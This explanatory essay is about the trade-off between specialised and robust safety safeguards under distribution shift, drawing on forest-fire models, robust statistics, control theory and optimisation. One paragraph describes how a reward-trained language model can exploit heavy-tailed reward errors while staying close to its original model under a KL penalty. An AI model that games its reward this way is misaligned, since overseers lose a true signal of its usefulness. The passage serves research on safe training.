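# Robust versus specialised safety interventions under distribution shift

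## What is the choice between a specialised and a robust safeguard?

A safeguard, or safety intervention, is any step to reduce harm, such as training staff or an AI model, or adding a filter, a rule or a physical barrier. Its designers expect certain failures and must decide how closely to fit the safeguard to them. A specialised safeguard fits them closely and usually gives the best protection if the designers are right. A robust safeguard fits them more loosely, giving up some of that protection in order to lose less when the failures turn out differently. Engineers of AI systems and nuclear plants, bank regulators, pandemic planners and the aviation industry all face this choice.

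A distribution describes which cases can occur and how often each does. The nominal distribution is the designer's best single estimate of the distribution of failures. A specialised safeguard is tuned to an anticipated distribution of failures. A robust safeguard's effectiveness changes little across a stated range of distributions, but its peak effectiveness is usually lower. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions people designed or tested a safeguard for and those in which it operates. Cases unlike those used to design, train or test the safeguard are out-of-distribution.

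Household wiring has safeguards of both kinds. A plastic cover over a wall socket is specialised. It stops a small child from poking something into the holes, and while it stays in place no shock begins. A residual-current device in the fuse box is more robust. It cuts the power when current leaks to earth, whether through a frayed cable, a wet plug or a drill bit in the wall. The cover protects the child better, because the device lets a brief shock through before it trips, but the cover doesn't protect someone drilling into the wall.

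### Robustness is relative to a range of changes

The residual-current device is narrow in another respect. It guards against one harm, and only when current leaks to earth, so it may not help a person who touches the live and neutral wires together. A safeguard can therefore cover few harms but many of the ways they arise, and the word "robust" alone doesn't make clear which kind of coverage the speaker means.

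The philosophers Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, give a definition that fills the gap. Robustness, on their account, relates a target (the thing that should stay stable) to a modifier (the thing that changes), within a limited domain of changes and up to a set tolerance. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M in the domain D with tolerance α if, for every m in D,

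d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α,

where d measures how far the target has moved and "do" means that someone sets M to the value m. For the device in the fuse box, the target is protection from a fatal shock, the modifier is the cause of the leak, and the domain takes in only faults that leak to earth. The right tolerance depends on the use. Freiesleben and Grote would allow far less slack to a model that supports clinical decisions than to one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

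When the modifier is the distribution of failures itself, the domain is called the uncertainty set, which is the collection of distributions against which a robust safeguard is meant to hold. Someone has to choose that set, and it cannot include every possible distribution. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift (2023)*, a study of how machine-learning methods cope with changed data, explains that if the relation between the observable signs and the outcome can change in any way, past examples hold no information about the new relation, so no method that learns from examples can be robust to such changes.

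Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves a related limit. Suppose a model sorts images of handwritten digits and must keep one fixed safety margin everywhere, so that whenever it reads an image as a 2, it must also read every image within a small distance ε as a 2. If a chain of realistic pictures links a 2 to a 7, each within ε of the one before, then a model that reads the first picture as a 2 must also read the second as a 2, then the third, and finally the 7. Only a trivial model, one that gives every image the same answer, meets the requirement. This version of the proof assumes that such chains exist, whereas Hornischer's main theorem derives triviality from four general principles about robustness and trustworthiness. Letting the margin vary from input to input avoids the problem, as does requiring stability only with high probability. Hornischer finds the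 first option too weak and the second promising.

### Forms of distribution shift

Let x stand for what a safeguard can observe about a case, and y for whether the case is actually harmful or harmless. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing (2021)* sorts shifts by which part of the joint distribution p(x, y) changes, and its categories cover some of the forms below. The other forms differ in where the change comes from.

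The mildest form of distribution shift, usually called sub-population shift, is a change in how often known failures occur. For example, a ski resort clinic staffs for broken wrists, but an icy season brings mostly concussions. The staff have seen all these injuries before. If the old mixture of cases was Σ αᵢpᵢ(x, y), where αᵢ is the share of group i and pᵢ is the distribution of cases within it, the new mixture is Σ βᵢpᵢ(x, y), with the same groups in different shares.

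New kinds of failure can also appear. A family keeps a fire blanket for burning fat in the kitchen, then buys an electric scooter, and the battery catches fire in the hall. Reweighting past kitchen fires would not account for the battery fire. In *Stable or robust*, a paper from the Santa Fe Institute, Jen writes that robustness directs attention to disturbances that differ in kind from those that the mathematical theory of stability addresses.

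The link between symptoms and an illness can change over time. In 2020 a dry cough and a loss of smell were clear signs of Covid, but by the end of 2022 the virus had mutated and both symptoms had become less common among infected people. Freiesleben and Grote give this as an example of label shift, which strictly means that only the frequency of the illness changes. The example fits concept shift better, because p(y | x), the probability of illness given the symptoms, became some other q(y | x). A doctor who knows only that Covid has become rarer can correct for that, but needs a new list of symptoms if the old one no longer identifies the illness as well.

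Sometimes an attacker chooses how a safeguard fails, as when a burglar learns which windows have sensors and enters through another. A safeguard that withstands deliberate attacks may still fail when something goes wrong by accident. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations (2022)* argues that a classifier's resistance to an attacker's changes is not necessarily a valid measure of its resistance to noise, measurement errors and other mishaps.

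Finally, the safeguard itself may change how people behave. For example, if a bank adopts a model to screen out risky borrowers, applicants may start making small financial transactions to raise their scores, which changes the population the model is used on. Freiesleben and Grote note that the usual remedy is to retrain on the new data, but that the retrained model goes through the same cycle.

These forms overlap, and they can arrive within weeks or build up over years. Hospital software that warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has gone through both. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* compared alerts before and after each health system's first Covid case. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% (953 of 10,159) three weeks before that case to 21% (1,363 of 6,634) three weeks after it. The hospitals had 35%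 fewer patients, but their staff received 43% more alerts. The count does not show how many of the extra alerts were false. However, *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, a review that mentions the episode in passing, reports that staff had to deactivate one widely used sepsis alert because it could not adapt to the change in patients.

The effects of a slow shift are less dramatic. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model built on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 on patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 patients, the model missed one more case among the 11 who had sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the 89 who did not.

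### Why distance does not measure danger

The size of a shift can be completely unrelated to the harm it causes. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested how 14 shifts affected AI models that make predictions from tables of data. Accuracy fell by 83.5 percentage points in the worst case, on data about forest cover, but rose by 9.4 points in another, on data about adult incomes.

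A distribution shift makes some cases more common and others less common. A model's accuracy changes only to the extent that the cases it gets wrong become more or less common. Suppose a pupil is weak in geometry and perfect at everything else. Replacing all the algebra questions in an exam with arithmetic would change the exam a lot but leave the pupil's mark the same, while adding a few geometry questions would lower it.

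Alarms that respond to statistical distance have the same problem. Nguyen and colleagues ran three such detectors, which flagged nearly every batch from most of the harmful shifts. They also flagged at least 90% of batches from most of the harmless shifts, and every batch of the income data, on which the model had improved. The team's own detector, which measures how easily a model can learn to contradict its own predictions, did better overall but still flagged almost every batch from two of the harmless shifts. The team argues that no monitor of this general type, working without the true answers, can track harm perfectly.

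A small measured distance between two models can also mislead. Developers who train a language model to earn a high reward score often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, based on KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. *Catastrophic Goodhart (2024)* shows that the penalty can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. The trained model can then remain almost identical to the original by this measure and collect a very high reward while becoming almost no more useful, because it exploits the reward rarely but severely. A bounded reward prevents this, and the paper does not claim that training will always produce such a model.

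A more direct test measures losses. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, define nominal conditions as those under which a system is known to perform satisfactorily, and write R₀ for its average loss under them. A shift counts as harmful once the average loss since deployment exceeds R₀ + ε, where ε is a tolerance fixed in advance. But measuring losses requires knowing the right answers, which often come late or never. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) observes that practitioners therefore rely instead on measures of drift in the incoming data, although these correlate only weakly with actual losses of performance.

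### A running example

The trade-off is easiest to see with invented numbers. Safeguard S, the specialised one, stops 98% of anticipated failures and 20% of unanticipated ones. Safeguard R, the robust one, stops 85% of both. Let q be the share of all failures that nobody anticipated. Then S stops

0.98(1 − q) + 0.20q = 0.98 − 0.78q

of the total, and R stops 0.85 whatever q may be. The two are equal when 0.78q = 0.13, which gives q = 1/6. This is the break-even share, the share of unanticipated failures above which the robust safeguard does better.

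| Unanticipated share q | Stopped by S, per 1,000 failures | Stopped by R, per 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 980 | 850 |
| 5% | 941 | 850 |
| 10% | 902 | 850 |
| 1 in 6 | 850 | 850 |
| 30% | 746 | 850 |
| 50% | 590 | 850 |

The one-in-six figure also follows from the two gaps. S has a 13-point advantage on each anticipated failure, and R has a 65-point advantage, five times as large, on each unanticipated one. So the two perform equally well overall when there is one unanticipated failure for every five anticipated ones.

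Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness applies here, with the share of failures stopped as the target and q as the modifier. R is robust over the whole range from q = 0 to q = 1, even with no tolerance for a drop in effectiveness. S is also robust if the range is short enough. Its effectiveness falls by only 3.9 points between q = 0 and q = 5%, so a designer who can tolerate a four-point drop may call it robust over that range. Stability alone doesn't make a safeguard good, since one that stopped no failures would be perfectly stable.

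The example makes two simplifications. First, it treats the 98% as fixed, but this is an average over anticipated failures, and a change in their frequencies can lower it even if q stays at zero. Suppose S stops 99% of one type of failure, which makes up 95% of the anticipated failures, and 79% of a second type, which makes up the other 5%. Together these give 98%. If the second type grows to half of the total, S stops only 89%. Second, the example treats the rates against unanticipated failures, 20% and 85%, as known. A designer can measure the 98% by testing, but rates against failures that nobody has listed have to be estimated from indirect evidence, such as tests on failures deliberately held back from the design.

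People who argue over S and R often conflate three questions. One is the empirical question of how large q is. The record of past failures is poor evidence about q, because q concerns failures missing from the list that the record helped to produce.

The choice also depends on how bad the unanticipated failures are. The formula weights all failures equally, but if the unanticipated ones each do more harm, R can be the better choice at a share well below one in six. Getting past a safeguard is also only one step towards disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats the initial failure, its spread, the failure of a protective barrier and the loss of any chance to recover as claims that each need their own evidence.

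As the table shows, R stops 130 fewer failures per 1,000 than S under the nominal distribution, where q is zero in this example. This loss of performance, accepted in exchange for protection under other distributions, is called the price of robustness. R may also cost more money, cause more delay or raise more false alarms, and any of these increases the break-even share. The choice depends on q, severity and these drawbacks, so it isn't enough to argue that a surprise would be catastrophic, which addresses only severity, or that surprises are rare, which addresses only q.

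## Why does tuning a safeguard to expected failures make it fragile to others?

Every safeguard uses resources such as money, space or staff time, and designers can't use the same resources to guard against another failure. The best plan for the expected failures therefore leaves little for the rest. Carlson and Doyle named the resulting property in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*. A system with this property withstands the disturbances its designers planned for but is unusually sensitive to others and to flaws in its own construction.

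### The forest model

Carlson and Doyle's main example is an imaginary forest. A forester plants trees on a square grid, and then a spark lands on one cell. If the cell is empty, nothing burns. If it holds a tree, the fire spreads from neighbour to neighbour until the whole connected patch has burnt. Lines of empty cells act as firebreaks, but every empty cell means one tree fewer to harvest. The forester knows how often sparks land in each part of the forest and wants to maximise the yield, which is the average harvest after one spark.

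The best plan has many firebreaks where sparks are common and few where they are rare. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, worked out how large each patch should be. Let the whole forest have an area of 1. Around any given point, let s be the area of the patch and p the probability density of sparks. A spark there burns s, so fire costs ps on average per unit of area. Firebreaks cost more per unit of area when patches are small, because small patches have more border for their size. In two dimensions this cost is 2ag/√s, where a is the price of a unit length of firebreak and g is a number close to 1 that depends on the shape of the patches. The forester chooses s to minimise the sum

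ps + 2ag/√s.

Enlarging the patch slightly raises the first term at the rate p and lowers the second at the rate ag/s^(3/2). The sum is smallest when the two rates are equal, which gives s = (ag/p)^(2/3). The same steps in d dimensions give

s = [ag/p]^(d/(d+1)).

Suppose sparks are 1,000 times rarer in one part of the forest than in another. The patches in the quieter part should be 1,000^(2/3) = 100 times larger. The forester can reasonably accept larger patches there because, although each fire burns 100 times as many trees, fires start 1,000 times less often, so the average loss per hectare is a tenth as high. But if the sparks move to the quieter part, each one burns 100 times as many trees as the fires the forester was used to.

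In an invented example, a forest of 100,000 trees has a busy half and a quiet half, and the forester expects 1,000 sparks in the busy half for every one in the quiet half. The tuned design divides the busy half into 500 patches of 100 trees and the quiet half into five patches of 10,000. A second forester, with the same total length of firebreak, ignores the spark records and divides the whole forest into about 302 equal patches of 331 trees.

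| Share of sparks in the quiet half | Average trees burnt per spark, tuned design | Average trees burnt per spark, even design |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (as expected) | 110 | 331 |
| 2.3% | 331 | 331 |
| 10% | 1,090 | 331 |
| 50% | 5,050 | 331 |

When sparks fall as expected, the even design loses an average of 221 more trees per spark than the tuned one, about 0.2% of the forest. The two designs break even when only 2.3% of sparks land in the quiet half, whereas the break-even share for safeguards S and R is one in six. The share is so low because a spark in the quiet half burns nearly 10,000 more trees in the tuned forest than in the even one, while a spark in the busy half burns only 231 fewer.

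Carlson and Doyle considered sparks falling evenly on a forest tuned to an uneven pattern. The frequency of fires then becomes proportional to their size, so the largest are the most common. The tuned forest is just as sensitive to construction mistakes. A single tree in a firebreak can join two patches, so that a fire in one burns both. A forest planted at random has neither weakness, since its fires follow the same pattern wherever the sparks fall, but its yield is much lower. Carlson and Doyle mention a common engineering remedy: planting somewhat fewer trees than would maximise yield and using the space for protection.

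The model leaves out wind, firefighters and any replanting after the sparks have moved. It also assumes that the forester knows the old spark pattern exactly and that the damage from a fire is proportional to its area. Carlson and Doyle write that the model is "at best remotely connected with forest management".

The formula is also only an approximation, because it treats patch size as if it varied smoothly from point to point. Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, show that this breaks down where firebreaks are sparse, as they are in the quiet half of the example. Under the formula, multiplying a given fire size by 100 should make fires above that size 1,000 times rarer, but in records of real forest fires they become only about ten times rarer. Versions of the model with separate patches and few firebreaks match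 the records better. They still put most of the firebreaks where sparks are common, so the direction of the effect is more certain than the factor of 100.

### What does it cost to avoid the largest fires?

Even if the sparks never move, the yield-maximising forest occasionally has an enormous fire, because some of its patches are enormous. Newman and colleagues therefore gave the forester an aversion to large losses. Instead of the share of the forest left after a fire, 1 − s, this forester maximises the average of

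u(s) = (1 − s)^α / α.

With α = 1, only the average harvest matters. Lower values give large losses disproportionate weight. At α = −3, for example, losing half the forest is about 19 times as bad as losing a tenth of it. At any negative α, losing everything is infinitely bad.

On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the yield-maximising design had a mean yield of 0.904. The risk-averse designs had yields of 0.900 at α = −3 and 0.888 at α = −5. Avoiding the largest fires therefore reduced the yield by 0.4 or 1.6 percentage points. Newman and colleagues warn that the reduction could be larger in other models, or where firebreaks are expensive.

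These figures do not measure what is lost by protecting against a distribution shift, because the risk-averse forester uses the same spark map as before and only dislikes large fires more. Newman and colleagues conjectured, but did not show, that the risk-averse forest would also do better if the sparks moved, because its largest patches are smaller.

A later simulation, in *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues, 2011), did move the lightning. It divided a grid of the same size among as many as 16,384 owners, who each planted trees to maximise the value of their own plot. Lightning was most likely in one corner of the forest, but the team then moved its centre to random places. The change did much less damage to forests with between 16 and 1,024 owners than to a forest with a single planner. A single planner puts nearly all the firebreaks near the dangerous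 corner, whereas separate owners also build firebreaks against their neighbours' fires, which spreads them across the whole forest.

With fewer than 256 owners, this protection left the total value of the forest fairly close to the best possible in most settings. With 4,096 owners and free planting, the value fell almost to zero, because a plot of four cells is too small for a firebreak to be worthwhile unless lightning is very likely. Large fires also became more common as the number of owners grew, even before the lightning moved. A forest can therefore become less sensitive to where sparks fall without having smaller fires, so Newman and colleagues' conjecture still needs to be tested separately.

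### Why does selection over short periods favour specialists?

A system can become specialised without anyone designing it that way. In *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, Zhou, Carlson and Doyle simulated the evolution of 1,000 small forests, each a 16-by-16 grid with a random initial layout of trees and gaps. In every generation, each forest had two offspring, and on average one cell in one of the two switched between tree and gap. The highest-scoring forests survived.

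Zhou and colleagues scored half of the forests, the "hares", on the share of the grid still covered with trees after a single spark. They scored the other half, the "tortoises", on the average share over every possible spark, weighted by each spark's probability. Any forest that scored below 0.4 died. The 50 best forests of each type kept a reserved place, and all the others competed for the remaining 900.

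The hares usually filled nearly all the open places, leaving the tortoises with their reserved 50. Then a spark would land in the corner where sparks were rarest. The hares had few firebreaks there, so their scores fell below 0.4 and all but their reserved 50 died. The tortoises survived and multiplied into the empty space, at first outnumbering the hares by about two to one. Once the places filled up again, the hares displaced the tortoises and the cycle repeated.

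The hares lead because a firebreak takes up space where trees could grow. Suppose a firebreak of eight cells in the quiet corner takes up 3% of the grid and saves 40% of the trees whenever a spark lands there, which happens once in ten generations. It saves an average of 4% per generation, so it is worth having. But in the other nine generations, a hare without the firebreak scores three points higher than a hare with it, and its offspring take the available places. By the time a spark lands in the corner, few hares with the firebreak may remain.

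The spark probabilities never changed in this experiment. The hares collapsed because each generation's score depended on a single spark, so their layouts adapted only to the common sparks. A safeguard can therefore be fragile even without distribution shift if the people who judge it have seen too short a record.

Without the reserved places, the descendants of one forest took over within about ten generations, before either type had evolved much, and chance determined which type won. Tortoises that won this way persisted, but hares eventually died out. Zhou and colleagues also describe an unpublished version with no reserved places, in which forests could migrate between a habitat with evenly spread sparks and habitats with uneven ones. Forests from the even habitat, which had firebreaks everywhere, moved in when the local specialists died and then evolved into specialists themselves. If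 this holds more widely, replacing a failed specialised safeguard with a robust one won't help for long unless people also change how they judge safeguards.

The experiment has its own simplifications. The forests don't cooperate, eat one another or exchange genes, and Zhou and colleagues chose the death threshold of 0.4 themselves. Lowering it lengthened the time between collapses but did not stop the cycle.

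### How can a system specialise too far?

The forester stops adding firebreaks to the busy half once they are no longer worthwhile, but a system that adapts automatically may have no such stopping point. Stromberg and Carlson (2006), in *Robustness and Fragility in Immunosenescence*, modelled the ageing of the immune system as an example of this. The body starts with naive cells, whose random receptors give it some protection against almost any infection. Each infection leaves behind memory cells, which respond quickly if the same infection returns. In one example, the second infection did about a sixth as much harm as the first, measured by the total amount of pathogen over the illness. But the total number of cells is fixed between infections, so every new memory cell replaces a naive one.

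Stromberg and Carlson simulated 400 successive infections drawn from 36 possible diseases, a few common and many rare. The expected harm from the next infection fell at first, as memory cells against the common diseases accumulated. It was lowest after about 250 infections and then rose, because so few naive cells were left that a rare disease could do great damage.

In the forest, tuning is harmful only if the sparks move. In the immune model, tuning eventually raised the expected harm even though the frequencies of the 36 diseases stayed the same. Something similar could happen in a workplace that adds a specific rule after each accident and cuts general training to make time for it. The first few rules may prevent the most common accidents, while the last few cover accidents that hardly ever recur and leave staff without the training to deal with anything else.

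The figure of 250 doesn't correspond to any human age, since it depends on the model's settings. Stromberg and Carlson leave out helper T cells and the mutation process that improves immune cells' receptors. They also accept that other kinds of deterioration may contribute to ageing. Their model shows that overspecialisation could weaken an immune system even when all its cells still work, but it doesn't show how much of real immune ageing overspecialisation causes.

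### Bode's integral

More cells would help the immune model and more firebreaks the forest, but feedback control has a limit that extra resources don't remove. A feedback controller measures what a system is doing and corrects it, as a person in a shower keeps adjusting the tap. This works if the water temperature drifts slowly. If the temperature fluctuates in about the time water takes to travel from the tap to the shower head, each correction arrives late and can make the next swing worse.

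Engineers describe this with the sensitivity |S(jω)|. It is the effect of a disturbance of frequency ω with the controller running, divided by its effect without the controller. A value below 1 means that the controller helps at that frequency, and a value above 1 means that it does harm. The engineer Hendrik Bode found that, for a stable system whose response to fast signals dies away quickly enough,

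∫₀^∞ ln |S(jω)| dω = 0.

The logarithm of the sensitivity is negative at frequencies where the controller helps and positive where it does harm, and the two must cancel. If a controller halves the sensitivity over one band of frequencies, it must raise it elsewhere, for example by doubling it over another band of equal width or quadrupling it over a band half as wide.

Stein (2003), a control engineer, compares the designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt but never get rid of it. Stein argues that the dirt has to fit into the limited range of frequencies that the hardware can handle. Spreading it too thinly to notice over the infinite range of high frequencies would require the system to respond very precisely at frequencies where real hardware is unpredictable.

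The limit is tighter for a system that runs away when left alone. The integral is then positive and grows with the speed at which the system runs away, so the harm outweighs the help. Stein gives the example of balancing a broomstick on one's hand. A short stick falls faster than a long one, and a person can make useful corrections only up to about two cycles per second. Stein calculates that sensitivity rises steeply once the stick is shorter than about a foot and a half.

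This law holds only under certain conditions, and Chen's *2 principles of feedback design* gives the general formula for stable systems. The integral is zero if the response of the control loop falls faster than in inverse proportion to frequency, as it does in many mechanical systems. If the response falls only in inverse proportion, the integral can be negative, which means that the help outweighs the harm.

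### A conservation law or a budget?

Some researchers have looked for a law like Bode's in living things. Science News' *Finding health in fragility* describes a "law of conservation of fragility" presented by the systems biologist Hans Westerhoff. Under this law, strengthening one part of a biological network always weakens another, so total fragility stays the same.

Other work suggests that any such law is far from universal. *Fundamental Trade-Offs in the Robustness of Biological Systems with Feedback Regulation* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) examined mathematical models of five simple genetic circuits. In three of them, a designer could make the circuit's output less sensitive to two of its biochemical properties at once, with no trade-off. In the other two, including one in which a protein suppresses its own production, reducing one sensitivity eventually meant increasing another.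 The analysis covers only small changes and the levels at which each circuit settles, so it could miss trade-offs in how the circuits respond over time.

In *Violations of robustness trade-offs*, Kitano (2010) suggests that trade-offs may hold only in well-optimised systems, which would explain why they appear in some systems and not in others. A design with room for improvement can gain robustness without losing anything. For example, moving a smoke alarm from behind a curtain to the ceiling improves its detection of every kind of fire.

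Measurements of yeast fit this idea less well. *Performance and robustness analysis reveals phenotypic trade-offs in yeast* reports that robustness came at the expense of performance for ethanol yield, biomass yield and cell dry weight, but that the two rose together for growth rate. The study's suggested explanation is that evolution has selected for fast growth in many environments but has not favoured high yields. If so, the trait under the strongest selection is the one without a trade-off, which is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from Kitano's argument. The variety of conditions under which selection took place may matter more than its strength.

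For most safeguards, the trade-off between expected and unexpected failures is better described as a result of limited resources than of a fixed total amount of fragility. In the forest formula, if the price of firebreaks, a, falls by half, the best size for every patch shrinks by 37%, in both the quiet half and the busy one. The forest then loses less to fire wherever the sparks land, which would be impossible if total fragility were fixed. Likewise, the definition of the specialised safeguard S doesn't require it to stop only 20% of unanticipated failures. More money or a better idea might raise that figure without lowering the 98%. A designer has to give up one for the other only after using up such improvements, when the design is on what engineers call the efficiency frontier.

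An unavoidable trade-off can still be a good one. *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness* (Khammash, 2016) describes the amplifiers that telephone companies needed for long-distance calls in the 1920s. The amplification of their vacuum tubes drifted so much that staff had to readjust them every hour. The engineer Harold Black solved the problem by feeding part of the output back into the input. In a modern amplifier that uses this method, large changes in the main component make almost no difference to the output, but a 1% change in either of two resistors changes the output by about 0.9%. Manufacturers can make precise resistors much more easily than precise amplifiers, so the new weakness does little harm. Specialisation is safest when the designer can hold the remaining sources of failure steady, as manufacturers can with resistors but a forester cannot with sparks.

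## How can the trade-off be drawn as an efficiency frontier?

An efficiency frontier is a line on a graph. One axis shows how well a design performs if the nominal distribution is right, and the other shows how much it could lose if that distribution is wrong. A design lies on the frontier if no other design does better on one axis without doing worse on the other. The second axis is harder to draw because there are several ways to measure that loss, and a design that looks robust by one measure can look fragile by another.

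### The insurance premium on an average

A chemist who measures the same sample several times usually reports the mean. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the mean has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimate. But a single misplaced decimal point can ruin it, so chemists and astronomers have long discarded readings that look wrong. Statisticians used to choose the cut-off by how often it would reject a reading. Anscombe and Guttman (1960), in *Rejection of Outliers*, argued instead that a rejection rule is like fire insurance. The premium is the percentage by which the rule raises the variance of the estimate when all the readings are good. The protection is the reduction in error when some of them are spurious. Anscombe and Guttman thought the likelihood of a fire matters less if the premium is moderate and the protection good.

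They reject a rule that discards every reading more than a fixed distance from the mean. A single extreme reading can shift the mean so far that all the good readings also lie beyond that distance, and the rule then discards the whole sample. They suggest discarding only the furthest reading, recalculating the mean and checking again.

Other estimates have the protection built in. The median is the middle reading. The 10% trimmed mean drops the highest tenth and the lowest tenth of the readings and averages the rest. The statistician Peter Huber's estimator is a compromise between the mean and the median, and it works like a tug-of-war. Each reading x pulls the estimate θ towards itself with a force ψ(x − θ), where

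ψ(u) = u if |u| ≤ k, and ψ(u) = k × sign(u) otherwise.

The estimate is the point where the pulls from the readings balance. If k is very large, the estimate is the mean, because a reading ten times as far away pulls ten times as hard. If k is close to zero, all readings pull equally hard and the estimate is the median.

In *Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1973) describes a test that John Tukey devised for such estimates. In it, most readings come from one normal distribution and a few from another with three times the spread. The table gives each estimate's large-sample variance as a multiple of the mean's variance on clean data. Huber's k is 1.5 standard deviations.

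| Estimate | Variance, all readings good | Variance, 10% of readings from the wider distribution | Share of wildly wrong readings it can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.80 | None |
| 10% trimmed mean | 1.06 | 1.30 | Up to a tenth |
| Huber's estimator | 1.04 | 1.30 | Up to half |
| Median | 1.57 | 1.80 | Up to half |

The columns match three requirements for a robust method in SMAC Group's *Robust Regression Methods*: it should be efficient if the model is right, reasonably efficient if the model is slightly wrong, and not excessively affected if the model is badly wrong. Efficiency means the smallest attainable variance divided by the variance of the estimate. On clean data, it is 100% for the mean, about 96% for Huber's estimator and 64% for the median. *Robust estimators* also gives the loss of efficiency for the 10% trimmed mean as about 6%.

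Compared with the mean, Huber's estimator has 4% more variance on clean data and 28% less on contaminated data. The median has 57% more variance on clean data and does no better than the mean on this contaminated data, so it is not on the frontier if the first two columns are the axes. Its advantage, as Hampel notes, is that a single gross error moves it less than any other estimate.

Huber's estimator tolerates as many wrong readings as the median does because each reading can pull on the estimate with a force of at most k. If the estimate moved more than k away from all the good readings, each of them would pull it back with the full force k, so the wrong readings could move it that far only if there were at least as many of them as good ones.

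The break-even share can be tiny. Hampel recalls a dispute from around 1920 between Ronald Fisher and Arthur Eddington over two measures of spread, the standard deviation and the mean deviation (the average distance from the mean). Fisher pointed out that the mean deviation is only 88% as efficient as the standard deviation on perfectly normal data. But in Tukey's test, the mean deviation becomes the better measure once 0.18% of readings come from the wider distribution. Hampel concludes from surveys of engineering, medical and other data that 5–10% of the values in a data set are typically wrong. The standard deviation, though optimal in theory, is the wrong choice for such data.

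This kind of robustness is suited to describing the bulk of the data. Hampel warns against using it to estimate quantities such as average income, where the extreme values are genuine and have a large effect on the answer. The same is often true in safety work. An engineer who used a trimmed mean of past flood damage to decide how high to build a dyke would leave out the most damaging floods, which matter most to that decision.

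### How many things can go wrong at once?

Planners face a similar choice when they know the quantities in a plan only approximately. Suppose a van can carry 4,000 kg and a parcel weighs 20 kg on average, but any parcel may be 2 kg heavier or lighter. A loader who trusts the average puts in 200 parcels, while one who assumes every parcel weighs 22 kg puts in 181.

The operations researchers Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim, who made the phrase "price of robustness" well known, proposed a setting between these extremes. The planner chooses a budget, Γ, and protects the plan against any Γ of the quantities going wrong at once. If parcel j has an expected weight aⱼ and a possible excess âⱼ, the loaded parcels must satisfy

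Σ aⱼ + (the sum of the Γ largest âⱼ) ≤ 4,000.

If all n parcels are identical, this becomes 20n + 2Γ ≤ 4,000. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that each parcel is equally likely to be 2 kg too heavy or 2 kg too light, independently of the others.

| Budget Γ | Parcels loaded | Price of robustness | Chance of overloading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0 | 47% |
| 20 | 198 | 1% | 7% |
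| 40 | 196 | 2% | 0.2% |
| All parcels | 181 | 9.5% | 0 |

Leaving out four parcels removes nearly all the risk, and removing the last 0.2% means leaving out another 15. The first few are so effective because heavy and light parcels mostly cancel out, but this depends on their weights being independent. A faulty scale at the depot could understate every parcel's weight by 2 kg, and a van with 196 of them would then be 312 kg overweight.

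In a survey of the field, Bertsimas (2011) writes that robust optimisation may be the only reasonable approach when the uncertainty is not random or nobody knows its distribution. When there is a distribution, a planner can calculate in advance how much protection a given budget provides. The van is safe against any 40 heavy parcels, whatever makes them heavy, but the 0.2% figure depends on the assumption of independence.

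### Worst-case sensitivity

The budget limits how many quantities can be wrong. Distributionally robust optimisation instead limits how far the whole distribution can be from the nominal one. Let f(x, Y) be the loss from design x when case Y occurs, and let the uncertainty set contain every distribution Q within a distance ε of the nominal distribution P. The worst expected loss is

V(ε, x) = max E_Q[f(x, Y)], taken over every Q in the set,

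and the designer chooses the x that makes V(ε, x) as small as possible. When ε is zero, the set contains only P, and the designer minimises the ordinary expected loss.

This seems to involve only one aim, but Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that it combines two. For small ε,

worst expected loss ≈ nominal expected loss + g(ε) × worst-case sensitivity.

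Worst-case sensitivity is the rate at which expected loss rises as the true distribution moves away from the nominal one in the worst direction. Its formula depends on how the designer measures distance between distributions, but it always measures how spread out the losses are. If every case led to the same loss, changing how often each case occurs would not change the expected loss.

The kind of spread depends on the uncertainty set. Under total variation, the absolute changes in the outcomes' probabilities can sum to at most ε. The worst change moves a probability of ε/2 from the outcome with the smallest loss to the outcome with the largest. Expected loss then rises by ε × (largest loss − smallest loss)/2, so the sensitivity is half the range of the losses and g(ε) = ε.

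Another family of sets uses smooth divergences, such as KL divergence. These penalise large proportional changes in any outcome's probability, so the worst change is spread over all the outcomes. Each outcome gains or loses probability in proportion to how far its loss is above or below average. The sensitivity is then the standard deviation of the losses, up to a constant factor, and g(ε) = √ε, so quadrupling ε only doubles the extra loss.

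A set's sensitivity can also fail to reflect how bad the worst outcomes are. Gotoh and colleagues examine a set that requires only that no outcome becomes more than 1 + ε times as likely as before. Its sensitivity is the gap between the average loss and the smallest loss. A designer who minimises this gap brings the best outcomes closer to the average, which may make the worst ones worse.

All these sets only reweight outcomes that the nominal distribution already includes, so they leave out new kinds of failure, such as the scooter battery fire. A set based on Wasserstein distance can include them because it lets probability move to new outcomes, while limiting how far it moves. The sensitivity is then the steepest rise in loss per unit of distance. Using such a set requires defining the distance between outcomes, such as a battery fire and a kitchen fire.

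### How varying ε traces the frontier

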